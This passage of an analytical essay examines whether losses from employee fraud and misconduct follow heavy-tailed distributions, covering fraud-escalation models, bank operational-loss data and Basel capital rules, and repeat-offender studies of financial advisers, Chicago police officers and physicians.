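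Authority to override controls should reduce the chance of detection. If a senior manager's position halves h from 0.3 to 0.15 while g stays at 0.4, the tail index falls from 0.75 to about 0.38, and the share of frauds above $1 million rises from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 6. Senior people may also cause larger losses because they control larger sums, which would multiply every loss by the same factor and leave the tail index unchanged. Restatements are recorded by company, so they cannot be used to distinguish these explanations. In the fraud survey, losses are about as concentrated among ordinary employees as among executives, which fits the explanation based on larger sums better than the one based on a heavier tail. But the survey clips the largest losses, which would best show the difference.

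Early detection should help most with the largest frauds. With g at 0.4, raising h from 0.3 to 0.45 lowers the median fraud only from $25,200 to $18,500, but it cuts the share of frauds above $1 million from 1 in 32 to 1 in 178 and makes the mean finite, at $90,000. A firm that judged its controls by the median loss would overlook most of the benefit.

This calculation assumes that better detection does not change the growth rate. Cheynel and colleagues show that it may, and that more intense detection can even increase fraud, because the manager identifies an ineffective monitor sooner. In the earlier example, suppose effective monitors caught 50% of frauds each year instead of 30%. The manager would start with a smaller fraud. But after five years without detection, the manager would be almost 90% sure that the monitor was ineffective, and would commit a fraud more than twice as large as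 under the 30% rate.

In the model, ignoring frauds below a certain threshold can also prevent large ones, provided the punishment is steep enough. If the monitor lets all small frauds pass, the manager learns nothing about the monitor's quality by getting away with one. The manager can then learn only by risking a large fraud, which the punishment deters.

Tolerating small frauds conflicts with the usual advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes research by Welsh and colleagues on how small transgressions lead to larger ones. The researchers recommend dealing with minor offences before they escalate. Tolerance might work if frauds grow because the manager is testing the monitor, but it would be harmful if they grow because cheating becomes a habit.

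Catching frauds early also means suspecting some innocent people. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) presents a forecasting model that uses Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit appears in many kinds of real-world numbers, to detect early signs of manipulation. In a test on companies not used to build the model, it flagged 90.58% of future misreporters one year ahead and 74.14% three or more years ahead. But its overall accuracy was 73.24%, so it must also have flagged more than a quarter of the companies that did not go on to misreport.

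### Other ways to get a heavy tail

Finding a power law does little to confirm any particular explanation of it, because simple growth processes easily produce power laws. *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series* makes this point about power laws in general, and argues that researchers have to look for evidence that distinguishes between the competing explanations.

Proportionally larger frauds at larger companies cannot explain the index of 0.65, because Cheynel and colleagues divided each misstatement by assets. Company sizes do have a heavy tail, with an index that Chen and Wang put at about 1. If every dishonest manager overstated profits by 5% of assets, the dollar amounts would be as unequal as the companies' sizes, but all these frauds would have the same size in Cheynel and colleagues' data. Company size may still contribute to the inequality of dollar losses.

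The possibility that large frauds are easier to find is harder to rule out. Suppose that quadrupling the size of a fraud doubles the chance of discovery. Large frauds would then be overrepresented among the known cases, and the measured index would be 0.5 too low. A measured index of 0.65 would correspond to a true index of 1.15, for which the mean is finite. This bias must stop at the size where detection becomes certain, so it cannot explain the far end of the tail. Greater scrutiny of large frauds would also cut their growth short, which would make the tail lighter.

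Auditors may not notice when a fraud grows gradually. In an experiment by Rose, Rose and Suh, reported in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, auditors did not react when executives' decisions gradually worsened, but they did see a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad tone.

The best evidence for the growth mechanism comes from following frauds over time. Cheynel and colleagues report that their tests support both the escalation and the role of learning. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2011) studied 49 companies that had faced SEC enforcement and also found escalation. The first misstatement was usually small, and larger ones followed.

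But their explanation is different. In about three-quarters of the cases, the first misstatement reflected an optimism that was not necessarily deliberate. When earnings then fell short, the executives had to admit it or hide it with a larger misstatement. Weaker monitoring than at similar companies did not seem to be the reason. About a quarter of the cases, including Enron and HealthSouth, met the legal standard for intent. *Maintaining a Reputation for Consistently Beating Earnings Expectations and the Slippery Slope* examines another source of pressure and finds that companies facing SEC enforcement had consistently beaten analysts' forecasts. Under either kind of pressure, a fraud could grow exponentially and produce the same tail, even if the manager learned nothing about the monitor.

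It is less clear that theft accelerates. If an employee steals the same amount every year and detection comes at a constant rate, total losses follow an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. The fraud survey's median losses rise roughly in proportion to duration, as they would with steady theft. These medians compare different frauds instead of tracking each one over time, so they are only weak evidence against acceleration, but they are a reason not to assume that embezzlement grows the way false accounts do.

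### Why fraud persists

In Fang and colleagues' model of why corporate fraud persists, the manager and the regulator correctly anticipate each other's behaviour. The model involves no learning about a monitor's quality.

Investors know that managers inflate earnings, and they subtract the amount they expect. But they cannot tell exactly how inflated a given report is, so undetected manipulation makes them less certain about the company's real earnings. As their uncertainty grows, they rely less on past reports and more on the next one, which gives the manager more reason to inflate it. The regulator also gains more from investigating when uncertainty is high, so it puts more effort into detection. Manipulation can therefore rise for a while and then fall as the risk of detection becomes too great. Once the regulator detects the fraud and the company corrects its accounts, the regulator relaxes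 its scrutiny and the cycle starts again.

When the model includes several companies, the regulator concentrates on the worst one. Managers at the others then face less risk and manipulate more, and fraud levels across the companies converge within about six quarters. This could produce waves of fraud even without a common economic shock. Frauds at different companies would then be correlated because they share a cause, the regulator's limited attention.

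The authors fitted the model to data from 1999 to 2017. Fraud persisted in the model even though the estimated penalty was 2.7 times the size of the detected fraud and detection cost the regulator little. The authors measured uncertainty by the volatility implied by the prices of a company's stock options, which they acknowledge also reflects things other than fraud. In the third of the sample with the least uncertainty, about 0.7% of companies per quarter had fraud-related restatements, compared with 0.9% in the rest. The amount of fraud in a quarter first rises with this volatility and then falls, as their theory predicts.

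That pattern is hard to reconcile with frauds that keep accelerating until detection. In *Fraud Power Laws*, a few managers go on to commit enormous frauds because they have come to believe that no one is monitoring them effectively. In *Everlasting Fraud*, scrutiny increases as fraud accumulates, which slows fraud at the worst companies and lets the others catch up. This mechanism explains why fraud never disappears, but it tends to make companies more alike, so it does not readily explain a heavy tail.

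The two papers also treat the average differently. Fang and colleagues fit their model partly to the average size of a fraud at detection, about 11% of the company's assets, which they describe as a precise estimate. If the tail index were 0.65, this average would not converge as more frauds were added. Both papers use restatements from Audit Analytics and divide them by assets, but Fang and colleagues include only companies with traded stock options, which leaves out many small ones. The extreme ratios may come mostly from those small companies, so the average could be reasonably stable for larger companies even though it is not for the full set.

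## Bank loss databases and the attempt to measure the tail

Banks keep better records of their losses than almost any other employer, mainly because regulators made them. After the trader Nick Leeson ruined Barings bank in 1995, supervisors began to treat operational losses as a separate type of risk. Basel II, a set of international banking rules from 2004, required banks to hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) against this risk. Banks that wanted to calculate the amount with their own models had to log every operational loss above a threshold, so their files cover routine losses as well as disasters.

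ORX, an association of financial firms, runs a database in which members share these records anonymously. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events, with gross losses of €674 billion, or about €522,000 per event. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, explain that banks report voluntarily, and that an event counts only if it cost at least €20,000 and the cost reached the bank's books. Each record gives the type of event, the business line and the relevant dates but doesn't identify the bank, so nobody can calculate a bank's losses per employee.

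### Internal fraud and misconduct toward clients

Most operational losses do not involve dishonest staff. The Basel categories include storms, computer failures, processing errors and fraud by outsiders. Internal fraud covers acts that involve at least one insider and are intended to defraud, misappropriate property, or get around the law or company policy. It is broader than occupational fraud because it includes cases such as a trader breaking position limits without taking anything.

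ORX shares its current breakdown by event type only with members and subscribers. The best public figures are older and come from the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009). The Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, collected 10.6 million losses from 119 banks. The table covers losses of €20,000 or more, and the last column shows each category's annual losses divided by its annual number of events.

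| Event type | Share of events | Share of money | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 18.2% | 52.4% | €866,000 |
| Processing errors | 30.6% | 24.9% | €244,000 |
| External fraud | 26.3% | 8.0% | €91,000 |
| Internal fraud | 4.2% | 6.1% | €437,000 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 17.5% | 6.0% | €102,000 |
| Physical damage and system failures | 3.1% | 2.6% | €246,000 |

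Internal fraud accounted for only about 4% of events and 6% of the money lost, but the first row also contains a good deal of misconduct. It covers aggressive selling, breaches of duty to clients and misuse of confidential information, alongside honest negligence and badly designed products. Some of that conduct broke the employer's rules, and some was what the employer wanted. Deliberate misconduct by employees therefore accounts for more than 6% of the money, but the categories do not show how much more.

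The banks' data ended by March 2008, before they had recorded most of their losses from the financial crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues studied over 700,000 ORX loss events and found that improper business practices caused most of the surge in losses that followed. These practices' share of total losses rose without a similar rise in their share of events. ORX later found that internal fraud was the only type of publicly reported loss with more events in the last quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter.

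The 2008 tables also show that the mean loss from internal fraud is a poor guide for a particular employer. Retail banking had 71% of the internal frauds and 33% of the money lost, with a mean loss of about €203,000. Trading and sales had only 2% of the frauds but 24% of the money lost, with a mean of about €4.5 million. The overall mean of €437,000 is about twice the mean for a branch network and a tenth of the mean for a trading floor.

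### Twenty losses out of ten million

The 20 largest losses in the 2008 exercise averaged €880 million each and came to €17.6 billion, or 29.5% of the total from all 10.6 million losses. Losses below €20,000 made up 98% of the events and 10% of the money.

Even with dozens of banks in the pool, the average loss varied widely from year to year. Among losses of €20,000 or more, it was €1.18 million in 2002 and €330,000 in 2003. The Basel Committee traced the high losses of 2002 to a few cases in which North American banks lost heavily because of accounting fraud at corporate clients. The ORX figures are steadier but still uneven. ORX's *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade* gives an average of €360,718 per event for 2020 and €231,651 for 2023, both well below the €522,000 for the whole database. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*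 puts banks' total losses at €13.8 billion in 2024, compared with an annual average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years.

A rough calculation puts the tail index of the 2008 data near 1, the border between a finite and an infinite mean. If losses above €20,000 followed a pure Pareto distribution with an index of 0.98, a sample of this size would typically have an average of about €300,000, and its 20 largest losses would make up about a third of the total. The actual figures are €312,000 and 33%. The fit is worse in the middle of the distribution, where the model predicts that 21% of losses exceed €100,000, compared with the 29% that banks reported. The estimated index would also have changed if a few of the largest losses had been different, so the match is suggestive at best.

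### Two estimates from one collection

Researchers had already tried to estimate the tail index properly. In 2002 the Basel Committee asked banks for their operational losses above €10,000 during 2001, and 89 banks reported 47,269. Researchers used these data in two well-known papers and disagreed about whether the mean is finite.

Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, pooled the losses of all the banks and divided them into eight business lines. He first fitted the curves insurers conventionally use. He then discarded all but the largest losses and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceeded a high threshold. Theory supports this choice because, for a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach this shape. The generalised Pareto described the largest losses well. Chen and Wang report that his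 tail indices ran from 0.7 to 1.2, with six of the eight below 1. But only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level, so the data did not rule out a finite mean in the other six business lines.

In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, de Fontnouvelle, Jordan and Rosengren (2005) separately analysed six large international banks whose records looked complete. They fitted nine distributions to the full range of losses at each bank. The heavy-tailed distributions usually fitted well, but many of the fits implied an infinite mean, which they regarded as implausible.

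They then turned to the largest losses and a corrected version of the Hill estimator. In small samples the ordinary version makes tails look heavier than they are, and the error grows roughly in a straight line with the number of losses used. So they calculated the estimate for many different numbers of losses, fitted a line through the results, and extended it back to zero. The corrected indices ranged from about 1.2 to 2.0 for the individual banks, and the six together gave about 1.5. All of these imply a finite mean. (The paper prints the reciprocals, 0.50 to 0.86, which are easy to mistake for indices below 1.)

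The correction has a sound statistical basis, and an earlier study of publicly reported losses had given about the same index. But the authors adopted this method after rejecting estimates that implied infinite means, and they judged plausibility partly by how much capital banks were already setting aside. If banks were setting aside too little, the authors would reject a correct estimate on that basis. They called their results preliminary because each bank had supplied one year of data, and they could not exclude a lognormal tail.

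The ranking of event types by severity was similar across the six banks. Misconduct toward clients was the most severe type, while external fraud and employment disputes were the least severe. There was no such consistent ranking for business lines. Each bank had too few large losses to establish statistically that the tail index itself differed between event types.

There is no reliable estimate of the tail for internal fraud alone. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that several distributions fitted several banks' internal frauds well, but with parameters they considered unreasonable. Paredes and Vega (2020), in *An internal fraud model for operational losses in retail banking*, simulated such frauds instead. In their model, a loss occurs when the combined effect of weak controls, a high volume of business, poor staff ethics and random shocks passes a threshold. They tuned the model to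 reproduce the average frequency and severity in ORX reports, so its largest losses result from its assumptions and are not independent evidence about the tail.

How long frauds go undetected may help explain a heavy tail. Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks took an average of 299 days to discover an internal fraud, and another 149 to enter it in their books. In the previous section's model of steady growth and random detection, 299 days corresponds to a detection rate of about 1.2 a year, so frauds would have to more than triple in size every year to produce a tail index of 1. Some trading losses may have grown that fast, but it seems unlikely for theft at a branch. The gap between trading floors and branches suggests that access to large sums matters at least as much as growth.

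### If the mean were infinite

Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin examined in 2006 what indices like Moscadelli's would mean for banks, and Chen and Wang have since extended the analysis. With such indices, a bank that gets more data by joining a scheme for sharing loss data would mostly get a larger average instead of a more accurate one. At an index of 0.7, ten times as many records typically multiply the average by about 2.7, because the larger sample usually includes more extreme losses.

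A second consequence is that the largest loss makes up much of the total. For an index α below 1, the total of a large sample is on average 1/(1 − α) times its largest loss. When α is 0.7, this ratio is 3.3, whether the sample contains a thousand losses or a million. With an index of 2, 10,000 losses would typically add up to more than 150 times the largest.

One strange result concerns pooling, the basis of insurance. Suppose ten banks each face one independent loss with the same Pareto distribution, and they agree to split the total equally. A single loss must exceed €10 billion to push each bank's share above €1 billion on its own.

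- With an index of 2, a loss above €10 billion is a hundredth as likely as one above €1 billion. There are ten banks that might suffer it, so pooling cuts each bank's chance of paying more than €1 billion to about a tenth.
- With an index of 0.7, a loss above €10 billion is still a fifth as likely as one above €1 billion. Multiplied by ten banks, the chance roughly doubles.

This calculation is an approximation for very large losses. Chen and Wang describe a proof that for Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less, pooling raises the chance of exceeding any given amount, however small. Anyone who prefers smaller losses is then better off not pooling, whatever their attitude to risk. In one model of a market for such risks, participants may swap their entire positions but never share them.

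### A ceiling at the value of the firm

Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb replied in a 2016 paper on operational risk that these means are only "apparently" infinite, since the bank's whole value is an upper bound on any loss. The data look Pareto because the bound is so high that almost no recorded loss comes near it. Their method stretches the scale of losses so that the bound moves to infinity while ordinary losses hardly change. They estimate the tail on the stretched scale and convert the result back, which gives a finite mean and a finite expected shortfall.

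Capping losses makes the mean finite, but the mean still depends on the tail index. The table shows the mean loss for a bank whose losses start at €20,000 and follow a Pareto distribution up to a ceiling, with larger losses counted at the ceiling. The tail indices span Moscadelli's range.

| Tail index | Mean with a €20 billion ceiling | Mean with a €40 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | €4.2 million | €5.1 million |
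| 0.85 | €950,000 | €1.1 million |
| 1.0 | €296,000 | €310,000 |
| 1.2 | €114,000 | €115,000 |

Doubling Cirillo and Taleb's upper bound on losses raises the mean by at most 23%, while moving from one end of Moscadelli's range for the tail index to the other changes the mean by a factor of more than 35. A bank can supply the bound because it knows roughly what it is worth, but it knows the tail index much less well.

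The bound also limits the result about pooling. If no loss can exceed €20 billion, a tenth share of one loss cannot exceed €2 billion, so pooling nearly eliminates the worst outcomes but makes some smaller, still serious ones more likely. The bound applies only to the bank's own loss, and creditors, clients and taxpayers may also lose money when a bank fails.

### Modelling a one-in-a-thousand year

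Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. The simplest was 15% of gross income, and the second used 12% to 18% depending on the business line. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank could use its own model if its supervisor approved. The capital had to cover the 99.9th percentile of annual losses, a level that losses would exceed in only one year in a thousand.

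1. Estimate how many losses occur in a year.
2. Fit a distribution to their sizes.
3. Simulate a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each, and adding them up.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times, and find the total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeds.

*Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas* (Garzon Rozo, Crook and More, 2017) points out that it is critical to model extreme losses precisely at such a high percentile, although operational losses almost never fit a standard distribution. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a bank that has $100 billion in assets and 500 losses above $10,000 a year. With a tail index of 1, their simulation gave a capital requirement of $5 billion.

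A shortcut gives the same answer, because in a heavy tail a terrible year is nearly always the result of one huge loss. With 500 losses a year, a one-in-a-thousand year is one that contains a one-in-500,000 loss. For an index of 1, that loss is 500,000 × $10,000, or $5 billion. It is about $1.5 billion for an index of 1.1 and about $21 billion for 0.9. With a hundred tail losses, the standard error of the index is about 0.1, so a bank could defend any figure in this fourteenfold range. The entire 2002 collection, from 89 banks, contained fewer than a tenth of the 500,000 losses needed to expect one loss of this rarity.

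In the 2008 exercise, the median bank had recorded no loss of €10 million or more. Banks filled the gap with scenarios, in which their staff estimated the size and likelihood of large losses that had not happened. At the median bank, scenarios made up 94% of the data points above €10 million.

These scenarios look much too mild beside the fitted tails. The typical bank expected to lose more than €88 million in a single event once in 100 years, and more than €194 million once in 1,000 years. So an event ten times as rare was only 2.2 times as large, which corresponds to a tail index of about 2.9. With an index of 1, it would have been ten times as large, or €880 million. The Basel Committee fitted lognormal curves to some of the scenarios to compare them, which may partly explain why they look so mild.

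Supervisors had other reasons to distrust the models. Banks that used their own models held capital equal to 10.8% of gross income at the median, compared with 12.8% at other banks, even though they suffered large losses more often for their size. Their larger size and better record-keeping may explain some of the difference in losses, but it is harder to explain why they should need less capital.

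Aldasoro and colleagues later compared two accepted methods on the same ORX data. One put the 99.9th percentile for the whole consortium at €57 billion, or 5.7% of its gross income, and the other put it at €117 billion, or 11.8%. The researchers saw this spread as some support for replacing banks' models with a standard method. The two methods' estimates of the expected annual loss, which is an average, also differed, at €24 billion and €45 billion. Proportionally, this gap was almost as large as the one at the 99.9th percentile, because the second method used a fitted tail to calculate both figures.

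### The ten-year average

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the modelling option, arguing that it was too complex and that banks' results were not comparable. The final version, agreed in December 2017, replaced all three approaches with one formula.

1. Measure the size of the business from its interest, fee and trading income over three years. Multiply the first €1 billion by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The sum is the baseline.
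2. Take the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years and multiply by 15. Call this the loss component.
3. Calculate a multiplier, ln(e − 1 + (loss component/baseline)^0.8), where e is about 2.718.
4. Multiply the baseline by the multiplier to get the required capital.

A bank with a baseline of €1.5 billion and average losses of €100 million a year has a loss component of €1.5 billion, so its multiplier is 1 and its capital requirement is €1.5 billion. If the bank then suffers an additional €1 billion loss, its ten-year average doubles, the multiplier rises to 1.24, and it needs about €360 million more capital. If the additional loss were €10 billion instead, the multiplier would rise to 2.14. With no losses in ten years, the multiplier would be 0.54.

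Regulators' decision to use an average is probably the best practical argument for using averages. They chose it despite having detailed loss records and a strong interest in the tail, and after letting banks try to model the tail for over a decade. Anyone can check the average, a bank cannot lower it by choosing a different curve, and two banks with the same records get the same answer.

The formula adjusts the average rather than treating it as a forecast of the bank's losses. It multiplies the average by 15 to reach the scale of a bad year, combines it with a measure of size that does not depend on past losses, and uses a logarithm to keep one disaster from overwhelming the result. The Basel rules therefore do not support budgeting for misconduct from a firm's own unadjusted ten-year average. In the 2008 exercise, the typical bank attributed only about 11% of its operational risk capital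 to expected losses and the rest to years much worse than the average.

Gareth Peters, Pavel Shevchenko, Bertrand Hassani and Ariane Chapelle argued in 2016 that the Committee should standardise banks' modelling instead of abolishing it. They objected that the draft formula produced unstable capital requirements, responded poorly to differences in risk, and could require more capital from a merged bank than from its parts. The final formula is simpler than the draft, which gave extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million, but the first two objections still apply. In the example above, the requirement jumps by 24% after the €1 billion loss and drops back ten years later, when the loss leaves the average, even if the bank's controls never change. A bank that has just entered a dangerous business keeps its low multiplier until losses occur. Tighter modelling standards might have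 made banks' estimates more alike, but they would not have supplied the missing observations of very large losses.

The Basel rules allow each country to fix the multiplier at 1, so that past losses have no effect on the requirement. The European Union has done so since January 2025. Its larger banks must still record their annual losses, but their capital requirement now depends only on the size of their business. Britain's rules, which take effect in January 2027, also fix the multiplier at 1. American regulators proposed in 2023 to let past losses raise the requirement but never lower it. A year later Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said a revised proposal would drop the adjustment for past losses.

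## Personnel records and repeat offenders

To find out whether a few people cause most of the harm, researchers need records that follow a whole workforce over time, including the people who never do anything wrong. Fraud surveys, restatements and bank databases do not provide such records, but researchers have them for financial advisers and physicians in the US and for police officers in Chicago. These records mostly count incidents rather than money, and the physician records concern negligence more than misconduct.

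### What luck alone produces

Suppose that 1,000 identical workers average 0.1 incidents each per year. By chance, about 905 of them will have no incidents, 90 will have one, and five will have two or more. About 95 workers, fewer than 10%, will account for every incident, and the unluckiest 1% will account for about 15% of them. This concentration is not evidence of any difference among the workers, and most of the next year's incidents will involve other workers.

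Researchers therefore have to show that incidents are more concentrated among a few workers than luck would produce. They can randomly assign the same number of incidents to the same workers thousands of times and check whether the real incidents are more concentrated. They can also split the record into two periods and check whether workers with incidents in the first have more than their share in the second. If they do, luck is an unlikely explanation, but the pattern could come from dangerous assignments that lasted through both periods.

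Even when workers differ in risk, a past record predicts less than the concentration of incidents suggests. Suppose that 900 of the workers average 0.05 incidents a year and the other 100 average 0.55, which again makes 100 incidents. In a typical year about 86 workers have at least one incident, but 44 of them are low-risk workers who were unlucky. More than half of the high-risk workers have a clean year. The 86 caused all of this year's incidents, but they will cause only about 25 of next year's 100. If the employer replaces all 86 with new hires of average risk, incidents fall by about 17%.

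A longer record helps identify high-risk workers. After five years, about 100 workers would have two or more incidents, and 76 of them would be high-risk, but those 76 would already have done five years of damage.

### Financial advisers

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the public records of all 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, sorts the disclosures on these records into 23 categories. The paper counts six as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

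In an average year 0.6% of advisers had a new misconduct disclosure, and 7.28% had at least one in their careers. Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27% had two or more. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce about 2%, because advisers worked for another 3.6 years on average after their first disclosure, at a risk of 0.6% a year. The gap remains large without relying on that 3.6-year period, which is much shorter than a career. If identical advisers collected disclosures at random until 8% of them had at least one, only about 4% of that group would have two or more.

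Some repeat disclosures may concern the same course of conduct as the earlier one. The chance of a new disclosure is 11% in the first year after an earlier one, about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. Related complaints could explain part of the early peak, but they are unlikely to explain why the risk is still more than double the average in the ninth year.

Advisers with a record were still 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a new disclosure than other advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year. This makes them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. But they are so few that they account for only about a third of new misconduct.

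The median settlement with a customer was $40,000 and the mean was about $550,000, a ratio of about fourteen, as in the latest ACFE survey. An adviser with five median settlements would have cost the firm $200,000, less than half the cost of one mean settlement. Counting repeat offenders therefore does little to identify who causes the most expensive losses.

These records include advisers who did nothing wrong, so they also allow a rough estimate of the average loss per adviser. Settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year, or about $700 per adviser. These figures leave out fines, legal fees and any misconduct customers did not notice.

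Firms punish misconduct, but other firms partly undo the punishment. About 48% of advisers leave their firm within a year of a misconduct disclosure, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of those who leave, 44% find another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that employ more advisers with misconduct records. The share of advisers with records varies widely between firms. In 2015 it was almost one in five at Oppenheimer & Co. and about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. The employer may explain some of what looks like a trait of the adviser, but the comparison between colleagues rules it out as the whole explanation.

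### Chicago police officers

Writers on police reform often claim that 2% of officers account for about half of all known misconduct. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020) tested this claim on 11,283 Chicago officers in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*. Over five years, these officers received 16,023 complaints from citizens, including 2,566 about the use of force. The data include complaints the department had not upheld, so they measure accusations rather than proven misconduct.

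The top 2% of officers received 26.2% of the use-of-force complaints. When the researchers assigned the complaints at random, the top 2% still received 18.3%. For complaints of all kinds, the top 2% received 14.4%, compared with 7.4% under random assignment. Force complaints look more concentrated than complaints in general mainly because they are rarer.

In the raw data, an officer in the top 2% had 17.4 times as many force complaints as other officers. In the random data, the ratio was 11. Chalfin and Kaplan divide the first ratio by the second and conclude that the top officers are only 1.6 times as likely to draw complaints after accounting for luck.

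This probably understates how much officers differ, because a ranking by complaints mixes high-risk officers with unlucky ones. If all officers had had the same underlying rate, about 20% would have received at least one force complaint, but only 16% did. In one common statistical model, officers' underlying rates follow a gamma distribution, which is skewed but not heavy-tailed. Fitted to the 16% figure, the model predicts that the 2% of officers with the most complaints would receive about 27% of all force complaints, close to the actual share. The 2% with the highest underlying rates in that model have about nine times the average rate.

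Large differences between officers need not last, however. Chalfin and Kaplan also ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by complaints during their first 18 months, the usual probationary period, and followed them for the next ten years. Most officers in the top 2% for force complaints during probation were not in the top 2% afterwards, though 17.7% were, about nine times the share expected by chance.

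The researchers then simulated replacing the worst officers with others from the middle of the ranking. Replacing the top 2% after probation would have cut force complaints over the next ten years by about 2%, and replacing the top 10% would have cut them by only 6%. Chicago was dismissing fewer than 0.2% of its officers a year, so replacing even 2% would have been a drastic change.

Waiting longer improves the prediction. With a five-year record, replacing the top 5% of officers would have prevented slightly more than a tenth of later force complaints. Replacing the top 10% would have prevented 16%, according to Freethink's *It's not enough to remove "bad apples" from police forces*. In the gamma model, the same replacement would prevent about 29% if each officer's rate were permanent. The gap suggests that much of an officer's risk is temporary, perhaps because it depends on the beat or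 shift, which the study could not observe. The study also excluded officers who had left by 2017. If some of the worst had already resigned, the simulation would underestimate the benefit of removing them.

Payouts follow a similar pattern. In a 2019 study summarised by the American Economic Association, Rozema and Schanzenbach compared allegations against Chicago officers with the city's payments in civil rights lawsuits. The 1% of officers with the most allegations had almost five times as many payouts as their colleagues and four times the damages. Officers below roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of allegations differed little from those with none. Replacing the top 1%, 120 people, with average officers would have saved more than $6 million between 2009 and 2014.

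If the top 1% of officers caused four times as much damage per person as the average officer, they caused about 4% of the total, and the other 96% involved everyone else. The summary treats this finding as support for the idea that a few bad actors largely drive the department's problems, but 4% is too small a share to show that. The saving of about $50,000 for each officer replaced was still worthwhile.

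### Physicians and malpractice

Records of paid malpractice claims do not support the contrast Egan and colleagues draw between advisers and physicians. The researchers call physician malpractice "quite random" because more than half of physicians eventually face a claim.

Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, analysed 66,426 claims paid against 54,099 physicians over ten years. About 1% of all physicians accounted for 32% of the claims. With roughly 880,000 physicians in practice, chance alone would have given the top 1% about 17% of the claims, a little over half of their actual share. Among physicians with any paid claim, 84% had only one. But physicians with three claims were about three times as likely to have another as those with one, and had a 24% chance of another within two years.

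Specialty accounts for some of the difference in risk between physicians. Neurosurgeons had about four times the risk of psychiatrists, which reflects the nature of brain surgery more than the surgeons themselves. *Physicians with multiple paid medical malpractice claims* (Black, Hyman and Lerner, 2019) compared actual claims with a simulation in which claims occurred at random. It found that bad luck was very unlikely to explain three claims in five years, even for physicians in high-risk specialties in high-risk states.

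In *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023) grouped 881,876 physicians by their paid claims from 2009 to 2013 and counted their claims over the next five years.

| Paid claims, 2009–2013 | Physicians | Share with a claim in 2014–2018 | Number with a claim in 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% | 27,925 |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% | 4,276 |
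| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% | 939 |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37.0% | 449 |

In the later period, 883 physicians had three or more claims. The researchers ran a simulation that let the claim rate vary by state but otherwise assigned claims at random, and it produced only 16 such physicians. The effect of a past claim was similar in high-risk and lower-risk specialties in Illinois, the one state where the researchers could check. The effect was no stronger in states that publish physicians' claims, so lawyers do not seem to be picking out physicians with a known record.

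The last column shows that past claims are of limited use for prevention. Of the 33,589 physicians with a later claim, 83% had none in the earlier period. Even in the worst group, 63% had no claim in the next five years. *Doctors With Multiple Malpractice Claims, Disciplinary Actions, and Complaints* (Studdert, 2017) compares the problem to predicting suicide. People who die by suicide are much more likely than others to have been depressed, but depression is common and suicide is rare, so a history of depression does not identify who will die by suicide.

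### What removing the worst few would achieve

The table compares what an employer or profession would gain by replacing the people with the worst records. The police complaint figures come from a simulation by Chalfin and Kaplan, and the others are rough calculations from published numbers. The calculations for advisers and physicians assume replacements have the same risk as colleagues with clean records.

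| People replaced | Share of workforce | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Police, most force complaints in first 18 months | 2% | 2% of force complaints |
| Police, most force complaints in first 18 months | 10% | 6% of force complaints |
| Police, most force complaints in first five years | 10% | 16% of force complaints |
| Police, most civilian allegations | 1% | 3% of damages |
| Advisers with any misconduct record | 7% | 29% of new misconduct |
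| Physicians with a paid claim in the past five years | 4.5% | 15% of paid claims |
| Physicians with three or more | 0.14% | Just under 2% of paid claims |

The gain for advisers looks much larger than the gain for police, perhaps partly because the advisers' records cover whole careers, while the police ranking covers at most five years. The estimate for advisers is probably also too high, since some repeat disclosures may concern the same matter. A physician who takes over a neurosurgery practice also takes on its risks, so actually removing physicians would prevent fewer claims than the table indicates.

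The case for targeting is strongest for physicians with three or more claims, because removing about one physician in 700 would prevent nearly 2% of later claims, though more than 98% would still occur. None of these estimates includes deterrence, which Chalfin and Kaplan think could matter more than removal. Officers who know the department is counting complaints may behave better, even if they never rank among those with the most.

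Most of the estimates also count incidents rather than measure losses. When losses are heavy-tailed, an employer could remove every repeat offender, prevent a sixth of all incidents, and see almost no change in its total losses because one enormous loss came from someone with a clean record. Whether that is typical depends on whether repeat offenders also cause the largest losses, and counts of complaints or disclosures don't measure the size of losses.

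### Does harmful behaviour follow a power law?

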